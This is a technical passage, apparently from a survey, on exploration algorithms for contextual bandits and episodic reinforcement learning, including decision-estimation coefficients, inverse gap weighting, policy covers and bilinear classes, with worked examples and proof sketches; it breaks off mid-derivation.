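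SquareCB's weakness is the factor √A in its regret bound. The bounds for older UCB methods with linear rewards grow only logarithmically with the number of actions, although these methods need the contexts to be fixed in advance. SquareCB treats the actions as unrelated, so a reward observed for one news article affects the exploration of similar articles only through the oracle's estimate.

### Large action sets

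The per-context minimax problem can take account of similarities between actions. Zhu, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces*, assume that

f*(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), g*(x)⟩,

where φ(x, a) is a known feature vector of length d and g* is an unknown function that turns the context into a weight vector. For news articles, φ could be a language model's numerical representation of the article, and a neural network could learn g* from the readers' clicks. The reward can depend on the context in a complicated way, but for any fixed context the problem is a linear bandit. The DEC is therefore of order d/γ, however many actions there are.

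Earlier algorithms for this setting had to go through every action in each round. Computing an exact optimal design, the evenly spread exploration distribution used for linear bandits, is NP-hard in general. Zhu and colleagues replace the optimal design with a *barycentric spanner*, a set of d actions such that any other action's feature vector is a linear combination of theirs, with coefficients between −C and C. If the features of the web page with 20 optional elements record which elements appear, the 20 layouts with a single element form a spanner with C = 1, because the feature vector of each of the million layouts is a sum of theirs.

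Suppose the learner plays the spanner's d actions uniformly, and let Σ be the resulting average of φφᵀ. If an action has coefficients c₁, …, c_d, then

φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ = d · (c₁² + … + c_d²) ≤ C² · d².

An optimal design would guarantee d. The spanner is worse by a factor of up to C² · d, which raises the bound on the DEC from order d/γ to order d²/γ.

Accepting this loss makes the search fast. Starting from any d actions with linearly independent feature vectors, the algorithm replaces one action at a time whenever this increases the determinant of the d vectors by a factor of at least C. The determinant is linear in the vector being replaced, so the algorithm can find a replacement by maximizing ⟨φ(x, a), θ⟩ over actions a for some vector θ. Many combinatorial problems have fast algorithms for this maximization, and hashing methods can do it for large databases without scanning every entry. About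 d² · log d such maximizations are enough.

SpannerIGW combines the spanner with inverse gap weighting. It first shrinks the feature vectors of actions with low estimates. This makes the search for a spanner harder, so the algorithm breaks each search into a series of linear ones. Its regret is of order d · √(T · Reg_sq). A simpler algorithm, SpannerGreedy, plays a random spanner action with fixed probability and the greedy action otherwise. Its regret grows as T^(2/3), but the learner can compute the spanner once and reuse it if the features don't depend on the context.

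### Experiments with up to 2.8 million actions

These algorithms also form a chapter of Zhu's dissertation. Zhu and colleagues tested them on oneshotwiki, a data set in which the context is the text around a mention of a concept and the actions are concept names. The larger version has 14,031 actions and about 2.8 million rounds, with feature vectors of length 50. The table gives 90% confidence intervals for the average reward, multiplied by 1,000.

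| Algorithm | Bilinear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 5.0–6.3 | 7.2–8.5 |
| SpannerGreedy | 6.3–7.1 | 6.7–8.3 |
| SquareCB | 7.6–8.6 | 10.4–11.3 |
| SpannerIGW | 8.8–9.7 | 11.2–12.2 |
| Supervised learning | 31.2–31.3 | 36.7–36.8 |

The best constant prediction scores 0.07. With the bilinear model, SpannerIGW clearly beats SquareCB, but with the neural network their intervals overlap slightly. The supervised learner, included as an upper reference point, scores about three times as high as any bandit algorithm.

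A second test shows more directly why the structure of the action set matters. Zhu and colleagues added copies of one action to a 311-action version of the data set. SpannerIGW's average reward stayed at 0.126–0.130 however many copies they added. SquareCB's started at 0.122–0.126 but dropped to 0.083–0.086 with 1,024 copies, because it explored each copy as if it were a new action.

The largest test used amazon-3m, which has about 2.8 million actions, feature vectors of length 800 and 1.7 million rounds. The algorithm chose five product tags for each item, three of them for exploration. SpannerGreedy had an average reward of about 0.44, compared with roughly 0.19 for an earlier tree-based method, but it took 160 milliseconds per example instead of 7.85. Zhu and colleagues credit the higher reward to the feature vectors, so the comparison is better evidence about the reward model than about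 the exploration rule.

### Smoothed regret

Without any structure, finding one good action among a million can take about a million tries. Zhu and Mineiro (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret*, address this with an easier benchmark. The user picks a base distribution over actions and a smoothness level h between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the best distribution whose density is at most 1/h times that of the base distribution everywhere. With a million actions, a uniform base distribution and h = 0.001, the benchmark must spread its probability over at least 1,000 actions, so it earns the average reward of the 1,000 best actions for the context.

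For this *smoothed regret*, the DEC is of order 1/(hγ) for every class of reward functions, and the regret is at most √(4 · T · Reg_sq/h). Here 1/h replaces the number of actions. When the base distribution is uniform and h = 1/A, smoothed regret equals ordinary regret.

The decision rule, SmoothIGW, is easy to sample from. The learner draws one candidate action from the base distribution and plays it with probability

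1 / (1 + hγ · gap(a)),

and otherwise plays the greedy action. With hγ = 10 and an estimated gap of 0.3, it plays the candidate with probability 1/4. Each round needs one draw, the greedy action and two predictions, so the cost does not grow with the number of actions if the greedy action is easy to find.

Zhu and Mineiro compared this approach with CATS, an earlier method with ε-greedy exploration, on five regression data sets. The action was a number between 0 and 1, and the loss was its distance from the correct value. With a linear predictor, the new approach had an average loss 12% to 35% lower than that of CATS on four data sets and about the same on the fifth. These figures come from single runs, with the settings of both methods tuned in hindsight. In a second experiment, the actions were 10,025 captions for *New Yorker* cartoons, 54 of which had the lowest possible loss. A version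 that adapts to an unknown h performed about as well as the best earlier algorithm.

A smaller h makes the benchmark harder to match but also raises the regret bound, and the best h depends on how rare good actions are. The adaptive version runs about log T copies with different values of h and gradually favors those that do well, which adds some regret. Smoothing is a poor choice when the best action is rare but an algorithm could use the problem's structure to find it. For example, in a linear problem, one excellent action may point in a direction that no other action shares. A linear bandit algorithm would find this action, but the smoothed benchmark gives it little weight.

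### FALCON: regression in epochs

All of these methods use an online regression oracle, but efficient online oracles exist for far fewer function classes than efficient batch regression algorithms do. *Beyond UCB* left open whether batch regression is enough for optimal regret. In *Bypassing the Monster*, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020) proved that batch regression is enough when the contexts are drawn independently from one distribution.

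Their algorithm, FALCON, divides the rounds into epochs. At the start of each epoch, it fits a reward function to the past data by least squares and uses this fit throughout the epoch. In each round, it applies the same inverse gap rule as SquareCB. The exploration parameter γ grows across epochs, roughly like √(A · n/log |𝓕|), where n is the number of rounds so far.

If the round number at which an epoch ends doubles each time, a million rounds need about 20 regressions, whereas SquareCB updates its oracle a million times. A learner that knows T can end epoch m at round 2T^(1 − 1/2ᵐ). A million rounds then take five epochs, which end at about 2,000, 63,000, 356,000, 843,000 and 1,000,000. An epoch that follows n rounds lasts at most √(2T · n) rounds. The regret per round in it is of order 1/√n, ignoring its dependence on A and 𝓕, so no epoch adds more than order √T to the regret. The number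 of oracle calls is of order log T for the doubling schedule and log log T for the schedule that uses T.

The total regret is of order √(A · T · log |𝓕|) up to a small factor, which matches the best possible rate. The difficulty in proving this is that the least-squares fit is accurate only for the mix of actions that produced its data, while the next epoch plays a different mix. Inverse gap weighting keeps the mismatch under control, because every action satisfies

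1/p(a) ≤ A + γ · gap(a).

The learner often plays actions that look good, but it still plays the others enough to expose a large mistake. With three actions and γ = 100, it plays an action with a gap of 0.3 with probability 1/33. In 10,000 rounds with the same context, that gives about 300 plays, enough to estimate the action's mean to within about 0.03. Simchi-Levi and Xu extend this argument from epoch to epoch by induction, which requires γ to grow at the right pace.

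A generalization, FALCON+, works with any batch regression method that has a known error guarantee, and fits it only to data from the previous epoch. If the expected squared error after T samples is err(T), the regret is typically of order T · √(A · err(T)). Both algorithms also work with delayed rewards, since they need an epoch's rewards only after it ends. This suits clinical trials, where results often arrive in batches.

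### Offline Estimation to Decisions

SquareCB and FALCON use nearly the same decision rule, but their proofs look unrelated. SquareCB's proof compares regret with estimation error in each round, while FALCON's tracks how exploration in one epoch helps the next. Foster and colleagues ended their 2021 paper by asking whether E2D could support offline oracles. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) answers this question for contextual bandits with an algorithm, Offline Estimation to Decisions (OE2D), and uses it to explain why the two rules are so similar.

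OE2D replaces the distance term of E2D with a measure of how well one distribution over actions covers another. For a fixed context, let p be the learner's distribution and q a benchmark, such as a single action. Then

Coverage(p, q) = max over g, g′ in 𝓕ₓ of ( E_q[g − g′] )² / ( ε + E_p[ (g − g′)² ] ),

where ε is a small positive number. When this value is small, two functions that nearly agree on data from p must also nearly agree about the reward of q. Given the estimate f̂, the learner solves

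min over p, max over q, of E_q[f̂] − E_p[f̂] + (1/γ) · Coverage(p, q).

Qin and Zhang call the solution an *exploitative F-design* and the minimum value the *decision-offline estimation coefficient* (DOEC). The difference E_q[f̂] − E_p[f̂] favors actions with high estimates, and the coverage term favors exploration. Unlike the DEC, the DOEC does not involve a true reward function or the error of f̂ at the next action.

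For A unrelated actions, the coverage of a single action a is at most 1/p(a). With this bound in place of the coverage, the objective for action a is

f̂(a) − E_p[f̂] + 1/( γ · p(a) ).

As in the exact solution for bandits, the best p makes this value the same for every action, here A/γ. This gives inverse gap weighting again, with p(a) = 1/(λ + γ · gap(a)) for some constant λ. The same approach gives a DOEC of at most d/γ for per-context linear rewards and 1/(hγ) for smoothed regret.

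The solution has low estimated regret, at most the DOEC. It also covers each benchmark q to within γ times the sum of the DOEC and q's estimated regret. FALCON relies on the same two properties.

### The regret theorem and the link to the DEC

OE2D explores without regard to reward in its first epoch. In each later epoch, it fits a regression to the data of the previous one and solves the design problem for every context that appears. Let τₘ be the last round of epoch m, γₘ its exploration parameter and errₘ the guaranteed squared error of its regression. If each τₘ is at least twice the one before and ε is negligible, Qin and Zhang show that the regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

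τ₁ + maxₘ (τₘ/γₘ) · ( maxₙ γₙ · Eₓ[ doec(γₙ, 𝓕ₓ) ] + maxₙ γₙ² · errₙ ).

The maximum over n appears because each regression depends on data that an earlier regression helped to collect. If the DOEC is D/γ, the first term in the parentheses is D. Choosing γₙ = √(D/errₙ) makes the second term D as well. For a finite class, errₙ is of order log |𝓕| divided by the number of samples, so the regret is of order

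√(D · T · log |𝓕|),

with D equal to A, d or 1/h in the three settings. As with FALCON, this takes order log T regressions, or log log T if the learner knows T. For smoothed regret, OE2D is the first algorithm to achieve the optimal rate with an offline oracle.

The theorem uses the average DOEC over contexts, while the bound for contextual E2D uses the DEC of the worst context. Very hard contexts that occur rarely therefore weaken the OE2D guarantee less than they weaken the E2D bound.

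Qin and Zhang also prove that any distribution p that certifies a DOEC of at most V certifies a DEC of at most V + 1/γ + γε, with squared reward error. To see why, let f be the true reward function for the context and split the regret against q into

( E_q[f̂] − E_p[f̂] ) + E_q[f − f̂] + E_p[f̂ − f].

Let I be the expected squared error of f̂ under p. By the definition of coverage, the middle term is at most the square root of Coverage(p, q) · (ε + I), which is at most Coverage(p, q)/γ + (γ/4) · (ε + I). The last term is at most √I, which is at most 1/(2γ) + (γ/2) · I. Adding these up and subtracting γ · I leaves at most V + 1/γ + γε. A rule designed for batch regression therefore also works with an online oracle, with almost no increase in the bound.

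Foster and colleagues bounded the DEC through the eluder dimension without producing a distribution to play. Qin and Zhang give a new way to find decision rules for E2D by building such a distribution step by step. Their procedure starts with no probability on any action and repeatedly adds a little to the benchmark with the largest sum of estimated reward and coverage term. When no benchmark's sum exceeds a set threshold, the procedure assigns the remaining probability to the greedy choice.

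The theorem does not show that a small DEC implies a small DOEC. For a bandit with cheating decisions that reveal k binary digits, Qin and Zhang bound the DOEC by order √(k/γ) + k/γ. This gives a regret bound of order T^(2/3) for OE2D, while E2D achieves √T regret in the similar problem with cheating decisions. It is unknown whether a better analysis would close this gap, or whether the DOEC yields lower bounds on regret.

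### Choosing between online and offline oracles

For finite classes, both kinds of oracle give the same regret rate up to logarithmic factors. An offline oracle lets the user apply standard regression methods and fit the model only a few times instead of updating it after every round. An online oracle's guarantee holds for contexts in any order, which matters if, for example, spammers change their emails in response to the filter.

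Misspecification costs about the same in both cases. Suppose 𝓕 does not contain f*, but some function in it is within ε of f* for every context and action. The squared error of the estimates may then stay near ε² per round, so Est can grow to ε² · T. Inserting this into √(A · T · Est) gives extra regret of

ε · √A · T.

Foster and Rakhlin prove a bound of this form for SquareCB with a constant of 5, and Simchi-Levi and Xu prove one of the same order for FALCON+. With 10 actions and ε = 0.01, the extra loss is about 0.03 per round, ignoring constants, and more data does not reduce it. Both results require knowing ε to set γ. Foster, Gentile and colleagues extended SquareCB to the case where ε is unknown.

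Qin and Zhang extend the misspecification result for offline oracles to per-context linear rewards and smoothed regret. They also allow an adversary to corrupt the rewards in up to N rounds, which raises the regret to order √(D · T · (N + log |𝓕|)). This bound matches that of an earlier method that uses online oracles.

OE2D can also handle contexts whose distribution changes moderately over time. If the density of the contexts never exceeds R times that of some fixed distribution, the regret bound grows by a factor of R^(3/2), which is about 2.8 for R = 2 and 32 for R = 10. An adversary who can choose any context may make R unbounded, and then only the online guarantee applies.

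## Reinforcement learning with a class of transition models

In episodic reinforcement learning, each decision is a policy for H steps and the observation is the trajectory. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1. E2D stays the same, so the new work is to bound the DEC and find a distribution over policies that certifies the bound.

### Why the trajectory matters

The combination lock is a standard example with two actions at each of H steps. One action moves the learner to the next step, and the other sends it to a dead end, where it stays without reward until the episode ends. The correct action varies from step to step, and only the complete correct sequence earns the reward of 1.

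If the learner saw only the reward, each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) sequences of 20 steps would be a separate arm. Suppose the estimate gives every possible code equal weight, as the aggregating algorithm does at the start. A wrong sequence earns 0, which the estimate predicted almost with certainty, so the learner gains almost no information from trying one. By symmetry, the learner can do no better than choose a sequence uniformly at random. The value of the minimax problem is still about 0.71 at γ = 100,000.

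A trajectory also shows the step at which the learner went wrong. Under the equal-weight estimate, no such outcome has probability above 1/2, whereas under the true code it is certain. The squared Hellinger distance is therefore at least 2 − 2√(1/2) ≈ 0.59 for every wrong sequence. A wrong sequence costs 1, so the value of the problem is at most zero once γ reaches 1/0.59 ≈ 1.71. The same bound holds for any other weighting of the codes if the learner plays the likelier action at each step. The aggregating algorithm keeps the expected estimation error below log 2²⁰ ≈ 13.9, so the expected regret of E2D is at most 1.71 × 13.9 ≈ 24, however many episodes there are. (Working out the code digit by digit takes up to 20 failed attempts.)

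A learner that sees the trajectory still has to plan its exploration to reach the later steps. Acting at random opens the 20-step lock about once in a million episodes, and Foster and Rakhlin use the lock to show that ε-greedy exploration can need a number of episodes exponential in H.

### Policy Cover Inverse Gap Weighting

In the *tabular* case, there are S states and A actions, and the learner doesn't know in advance how they resemble one another. Inverse gap weighting over all policies would give a DEC bound proportional to the number of policies, which is 2⁵⁰ with 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps. But every trajectory in that example is made up of combinations of a step, a state and an action, and there are only HSA = 100 of these. Foster and colleagues therefore explore with a *policy cover*, a short list of policies that together reach every combination as well as possible.

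Let d_h(s, a; π) be the probability, under the estimated model M̄, that policy π is in state s at step h and takes action a there. Let gap(π) be the estimated loss of π, meaning its shortfall in total reward from the best policy under M̄. Policy Cover Inverse Gap Weighting (PC-IGW) then has two steps:

1. For each step h, state s and action a, find the policy π that maximizes d_h(s, a; π) / (2HSA + η · gap(π)).
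2. Play each policy on this list, and also the greedy policy for M̄, with probability 1/(λ + η · gap(π)), where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The parameter η is γ/(21H²), and λ lies between 1 and 2HSA. Earlier work on policy covers maximized only the probability of visiting a state. Dividing that probability by the estimated loss makes the learner prefer ways of reaching the state that have lower estimated loss, and Foster and colleagues need this for regret of order √T.

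### A process with three states

A simple example is a process with two steps, two actions and three states, called start, left and right. Every episode begins in start. According to the estimate, action a leads to left with probability 0.8 and to right with probability 0.2, while action b always leads to right. Only the second step has rewards. In left, the estimated means are 0.9 for a and 0.5 for b. In right, they are 0.4 for a and 0.3 for b.

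The greedy policy always plays a, and its estimated value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Here 2HSA is 24. To try action b in the right state, the learner has two options:

- It can play b at the start, which always reaches the right state but has an estimated loss of 0.5. The ratio is 1/(24 + 0.5η).
- It can play a at the start and b only if it happens to land in the right state. This works in one episode out of five, and the estimated loss is just 0.02. The ratio is 0.2/(24 + 0.02η).

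The direct route has the higher ratio when η is below 240, and the cheap route does when η is above 240. The table shows the final distribution for one value of η on each side.

| Policy | Estimated loss | Probability at η = 100 | Probability at η = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then a (greedy) | 0 | 0.926 | 0.947 |
| a, then b if in left | 0.32 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| a, then b if in right | 0.02 | not in the cover | 0.047 |
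| b, then a | 0.40 | 0.024 | 0.002 |
| b, then b | 0.50 | 0.020 | not in the cover |

At η = 1,000, the route with the smaller loss per try tries b in the right state in about 0.95% of episodes, with an estimated loss of 0.00095 per episode. Inverse gap weighting would give the direct route a probability of only 0.2%, with about the same loss per episode. The first route therefore yields nearly five times as much data for the same loss.

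With H = 2, these values of η correspond to γ = 8,400 and γ = 84,000. Such large numbers come from loose constants in the proof, which Foster and Rakhlin say they made no effort to optimize.

### The proof

Let M be the model that the adversary picks, with best policy π_M. The regret under M has to be bounded by the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories under M and under M̄, on the policies that the learner plays. The learner, however, can compute visit probabilities only under its estimate. A *change-of-measure lemma* gets around this in two ways. First, for any c > 0,

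E[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) ] ≤ E[ f_M(π_M) − f_M̄(π) ] + c · E[ D²( M(π), M̄(π) ) ] + 1/(4c),

so the learner's reward under M can be exchanged for its reward under M̄. This holds because the two mean rewards of a policy can't differ by more than the (unsquared) Hellinger distance between its trajectories.

Second, let err_h(s, a) be the *total variation distance* between the two models' predictions after action a in state s at step h. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. For a trajectory generated under M̄, the expected sum of squared errors is at most of order H times the squared Hellinger distance between the two models' distributions over whole trajectories. The factor is 8H when only the transitions are unknown.

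It remains to bound E[ f_M(π_M) − f_M̄(π) ], which splits into three parts:

E[ gap(π) ] + [ f_M(π_M) − f_M̄(π_M) ] − gap(π_M).

The first part is the estimated regret from exploring. Each policy contributes less than 1/η, as in the bandit case, so the total is at most 2HSA/η.

For the second part, the *simulation lemma* says that the values of one policy under two models differ by at most the sum of the one-step errors along the way:

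f_M(π_M) − f_M̄(π_M) ≤ Σ d_h(s, a; π_M) · err_h(s, a),

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. These errors are weighted by the visits of π_M, a policy that the learner may never play. Let d̄_h(s, a) be the learner's own average visit probability. For any b > 0, the sum is at most

(1/(2b)) · Σ d_h(s, a; π_M)² / d̄_h(s, a) + (b/2) · Σ d̄_h(s, a) · err_h(s, a)².

The second sum contains only errors on trajectories that the learner does generate, so the change-of-measure lemma takes care of it. The first sum is where the policy cover comes in. Write π′ for the policy on the list for (h, s, a). The learner plays π′ with probability at least 1/(2HSA + η · gap(π′)), and no policy has a better ratio, so

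d̄_h(s, a) ≥ d_h(s, a; π′) / (2HSA + η · gap(π′)) ≥ d_h(s, a; π_M) / (2HSA + η · gap(π_M)).

Each term in the first sum is therefore at most d_h(s, a; π_M) · (2HSA + η · gap(π_M)). The visit probabilities add up to 1 at each step, so the whole sum is at most H · (2HSA + η · gap(π_M)). With b = ηH/2, the first sum contributes at most

2HSA/η + gap(π_M),

and the last term cancels the −gap(π_M) in the decomposition. Inverse gap weighting for bandits depends on the same cancellation. The learner may rarely visit the states that π_M needs, but only if π_M looks bad under the estimate, and then M has to overcome that estimated loss before it can cause any regret.

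Collecting the terms and setting η = γ/(21H²), Foster and colleagues obtain

dec_γ(𝓜, M̄) ≤ 95 · H³SA/γ

for every tabular M̄. One factor of H counts the steps in the policy cover. The other two come from the choice of b and from the change-of-measure lemma.

Posterior sampling gives a bound of 26 · H²SA/γ on the dual problem, which is better by a factor of H and also holds for estimates outside the class. As with bandits, that argument doesn't give the learner a distribution to play, whereas PC-IGW does. Linear programming can find PC-IGW's policies in polynomial time.

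### Estimating the transitions

PC-IGW plans in the estimated model, so the estimate has to be a Markov decision process. The aggregating algorithm usually returns a mixture that is not one. Foster and Rakhlin instead use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary observation of every next state:

P̂_h(s′ | s, a) = ( n_h(s, a, s′) + 1 ) / ( n_h(s, a) + S ),

where n_h(s, a) counts the past visits and n_h(s, a, s′) counts those that led to s′. With 5 states, if an action led to the same state on all three of its trials, the estimate gives that state probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/8. No transition ever gets probability zero, so the log loss stays finite.

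The log loss of a trajectory is a sum over its steps, so each combination of step, state and action is its own small prediction problem. The log-loss regret in each is at most S · log(e(T + S)). If the rewards are known, adding up all HSA of them gives

Est ≤ HS²A · log(e(T + S)) + 2 log(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Together with the DEC bound, this yields regret of order √(H⁴S³A²T), up to a logarithmic factor. Foster and colleagues knew of no earlier algorithm without a prior that achieved a guarantee for reinforcement learning without confidence sets or optimism.

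The E2D guarantee is weak, though. The best possible rate under the same reward scaling is √(HSAT). UCB-VI, an optimistic algorithm, starts from similar transition counts, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions and plans as if the bonuses were real rewards. Foster and Rakhlin prove a bound of order HS√(AT) for a simple version of it. For 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, the best possible rate gives 10,000, UCB-VI gives about 71,000 and E2D gives 2.2 million, more than the maximum possible regret. With the constant 95 and the logarithm included, the E2D bound exceeds the maximum possible regret until there are about 50 billion episodes.

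The E2D bound is too high by a factor of about 224 in this example. Part of the excess comes from the DEC bound. Foster and colleagues prove that the DEC is at least HSA/(512γ) for some estimate, provided γ and H are large enough. Their proof uses a binary tree where the learner can wait or act at each leaf. One secret combination of leaf, step and action gives slightly more reward than the others, and the learner can test only one combination per episode. If the DEC were of order HSA/γ, the regret bound would shrink by a factor of H = 10. The remaining factor of √(HS²A) ≈ 22 comes from estimating all the transition probabilities.

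### Bilinear classes

A robot with a camera may never see the same image twice, so a regret bound that grows with the number of states is useless for it. A small model class is not enough to remove this dependence. Foster and Rakhlin cite a class of S models, with S states, two actions and H steps per episode, on which every algorithm has regret of at least order √(min{S, 2^H} · T), capped at order T. With 1,000 states and 20 steps, log |𝓜| is only 6.9, but the lower bound is still of order √(1,000 · T), with the same cap. The models also need shared structure, so that what the learner finds out under one policy applies to others.

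In *Bilinear Classes*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2021) proposed a condition concerning optimal values that covers nearly all the settings then known to be learnable from a polynomial number of episodes. For a model M, let Q_h(s, a) be the expected reward under M from step h onward if the learner takes action a in state s and then acts optimally, and let V_h(s) be the largest Q_h(s, a) over all actions. If M is correct, Q_h(s_h, a_h) equals the expected value of r_h + V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}). The difference between these two quantities is the *Bellman residual*, which measures how inconsistent M's values are with the true process.

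The residuals account for everything that M promises beyond the estimate. If π_M runs in M̄, then

f_M(π_M) − f_M̄(π_M) = Σ_h E[ Q_h(s_h, a_h) − r_h − V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) ].

Since π_M takes the best action under M, Q_h(s_h, a_h) = V_h(s_h). The values at successive steps therefore cancel, leaving the initial value under M minus the rewards under M̄.

In the version of the definition that Foster and colleagues use, 𝓜 is a *bilinear class* of dimension d if, for each estimate M̄ in 𝓜 and step h, every model M has two vectors of length d, X_h(M) and W_h(M), with the following properties:

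- The expected Bellman residual of M at step h, when π_M runs in M̄, is at most |⟨X_h(M), W_h(M)⟩| in absolute value. For M = M̄, the vector W_h is zero.
- For any two models M and M′, the learner can estimate ⟨X_h(M), W_h(M′)⟩ from data. It follows π_M up to step h, takes the action at step h from an *estimation policy*, and averages a known function of the state, action, reward and next state.

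Roughly, X_h(M) describes where π_M takes the learner, and W_h(M) describes where M differs from the estimate. In the tabular case, X_h lists the visit probabilities of all state-action pairs and W_h lists the residual at each pair, so d is at most SA.

In the three-state process, suppose M agrees with the estimate except that action b in the right state gives reward 1 instead of 0.3. Then π_M plays b twice. At the second step, X has a 1 for the pair (right, b), W has 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 there, and all other entries are zero. The product is 0.7, which is how much more reward M predicts than the estimate does. X is zero at that pair for the greedy policy, so playing that policy gives no information about this disagreement.

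Foster and Rakhlin work out the dimension for several settings under the closely related notion of *Bellman rank*, the rank of the matrix of expected residuals for each policy and candidate value function.

| Setting | Assumption | Dimension at most |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | S states and A actions | SA |
| Low-rank | transition probabilities and mean rewards are linear in d features of the state and action | d |
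| Low occupancy complexity | every policy's visit probabilities are linear in d features | d |
| Linear Q and V | both optimal value functions are linear in d known features | 2d |
| Linear control with quadratic costs | the state is a vector of length d that evolves linearly with noise | d² + 1 |
| Block | each observation identifies one of Z hidden states | Z |

The camera robot fits the last row if each image determines which of a few dozen rooms the robot is in, even though the robot doesn't know at first which images belong to which room. Linear mixtures of known transition models are also bilinear classes. Some learnable problems do not have low Bellman rank, including certain problems that satisfy coverability. Foster and Rakhlin note that no single known condition covers them all.

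### Optimal design instead of a list

A policy cover with one policy for each state and action is impossible when there are infinitely many states. A bilinear class doesn't need one, because the vectors X_h(M) have only d dimensions. Foster and colleagues instead use a G-optimal design, as in linear bandits, but the design is a distribution over models, with the vectors X_h(M) as features. If a model differs from the estimate in a way that matters for its own best policy, the policies in the design are likely to reveal the difference.

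The algorithm balances coverage against loss as in the linear bandit construction. It rescales the vectors by estimated loss, mixes the design equally with the estimate M̄, and applies inverse gap weights. The only new step is to compute a separate design for each of the H steps and average them before mixing in M̄.

If the estimation policy is π_M itself, this certifies a DEC of at most 9 · H³L²d/γ, where L is an upper bound on the size of the function that the learner averages. An approximate design raises the bound in proportion to its error factor. For classes with Bellman rank d, Foster and Rakhlin report an improved bound of order H²d/γ. E2D then has regret of order

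H · √(d · T · log |𝓜|)

for a finite model class, with no dependence on the number of states.

### When the learner needs data from another policy

In some settings, such as the block setting, the estimation policy has to differ from π_M. Each candidate model M′ predicts the outcome of the action that its own policy π_M′ would take in each room. Running π_M brings the robot to the right rooms, but the actions it takes there may differ from those of π_M′. To test every M′ with the same data, the robot can take a random action at step h and reweight the outcomes.

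Foster and colleagues handle this by building the extra exploration into the policy. At every step, the learner follows the estimation policy with probability α/H and π_M otherwise. It deviates from π_M at some point in at most a fraction α of episodes, so the deviations cost at most α per episode. But the data it needs also arrive only in proportion to α. For posterior sampling in the dual problem, the two effects give a bound of

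α + 4H³L²d/(αγ).

The best α makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes 4 · √(H³L²d/γ). An explicit rule based on optimal design gives a bound with the same dependence on γ and d but an extra factor of √H.

The DEC bound now shrinks like 1/√γ instead of 1/γ, so balancing it against the estimation error gives regret of order (d · Est)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), ignoring factors of H and L. Over a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. ε-greedy exploration in bandits also has regret of order T^(2/3), for the same reason. The algorithm of Du and colleagues also relies on forced exploration and has the same dependence on T. Foster and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm with √T regret for bilinear classes in general.

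### The cost of a full model

All these bounds contain the error of estimating the complete model, including every transition probability that affects the trajectory. This error adds little to the bounds when prior knowledge narrows the dynamics down to a list. For example, a simulator with six unknown settings and 100 candidate values for each gives 10¹² possible models, but log |𝓜| is only about 28.

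In other problems the model is far more complicated than the decision requires. A low-rank process has transition probabilities of the form

P_h(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(s′)⟩,

where the learner knows the features φ but not the vectors μ_h(s′). With 10 features and a million states, μ_h contains 10 million unknown numbers for each step. The optimal value function is also linear in φ, and only 10 numbers per step describe it. Similarly, a full model of the camera robot has to predict what the images in each room look like, down to the shadows on the wall, although the best action depends only on the room. Regret bounds that depend on the value functions alone are possible for some of these classes, but they require a different measure of error and a different kind of estimate.

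## Optimistic estimation and learning from value functions

Suppose that each unknown number in the low-rank process with 10 features and a million states can take 100 values, and an episode has 10 steps. The logarithm of the class size is then about 460 million for the transition models and 460 for the optimal value functions. If a learner needs only the values, its regret bound should not have to depend on the larger figure. Ideally, it would use an oracle that estimates the optimal value function Q directly, from a class 𝓠 that contains the true one.

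Such an oracle needs a measure of error that does not involve transition probabilities. The Bellman residual suggests one, because for the true Q its mean is zero under every policy:

D^π(Q ‖ M) = Σ_h ( E[ Q_h(s_h, a_h) − r_h − V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) ] )²,

where V_{h+1}(s) is the largest Q_{h+1}(s, a) over all actions and the trajectory comes from running policy π in model M. The estimate stands to the left of the double bar and the model that generates the data to the right. The learner can estimate this quantity from Q and real trajectories alone.

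The ordinary DEC is far too large with this measure, even for the 20-step combination lock. Suppose the estimate assigns value 0 to everything. A wrong sequence leads to the dead end and earns nothing, so every residual is zero. The trajectory shows where the learner went wrong, but the residuals don't reflect this, because the estimated value is 0 both in the dead end and on the correct path. Only the complete code produces a nonzero residual, so the learner again faces about a million separate arms. The value of the game is still about 0.9 at γ = 100,000. Foster and colleagues (2022) prove that the DEC is generally at least of order min{2^H/γ, 1}.

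Acting on an overestimate produces data that contradict it, whereas acting on an underestimate may not. Suppose the estimate assigns value 1 to some wrong code. A learner that follows this code ends up in the dead end, where the estimated value drops from 1 to 0 without any reward, so the residual at that step is 1.

### The optimistic version of E2D

Foster and colleagues therefore require the oracle to avoid underestimating the optimal value. Write V* for the true optimal value f*(π*), and V(M) for the optimal value under a model M. Each round, the oracle returns a distribution μₜ over estimates. The *optimistic estimation error* is

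OptEst = Σₜ E[ D^πₜ(M̂ₜ ‖ M*) + (1/γ) · ( V* − V(M̂ₜ) ) ],

with M̂ₜ drawn from μₜ and πₜ from pₜ. The second term is positive when the estimated optimal value is too low and negative when it is too high. The estimate can be a value function instead of a full model, because Q determines both the best policy and its predicted reward.

The decision rule solves a new minimax problem, whose value is the *optimistic DEC*:

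o-dec_γ(𝓜, μ) = min over p, max over M in 𝓜, of E[ V(M̄) − f_M(π) − γ · D^π(M̄ ‖ M) ],

with M̄ drawn from μ and π from p. In the ordinary DEC, the first term is V(M), the optimal value under the adversary's model. Here it is the optimal value under the estimate, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing a model with a high reward that the learner has overlooked.

The regret in round t splits into three parts:

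V* − f*(πₜ) = [ V* − V(M̂ₜ) ] + [ V(M̂ₜ) − f*(πₜ) − γ · D^πₜ(M̂ₜ ‖ M*) ] + γ · D^πₜ(M̂ₜ ‖ M*).

The middle part is the objective of the game with M = M*. Since M* is in the class and pₜ solves the game, its expected value is at most the optimistic DEC. The first and last parts add up to γ times the round's optimistic estimation error. Summing over rounds gives

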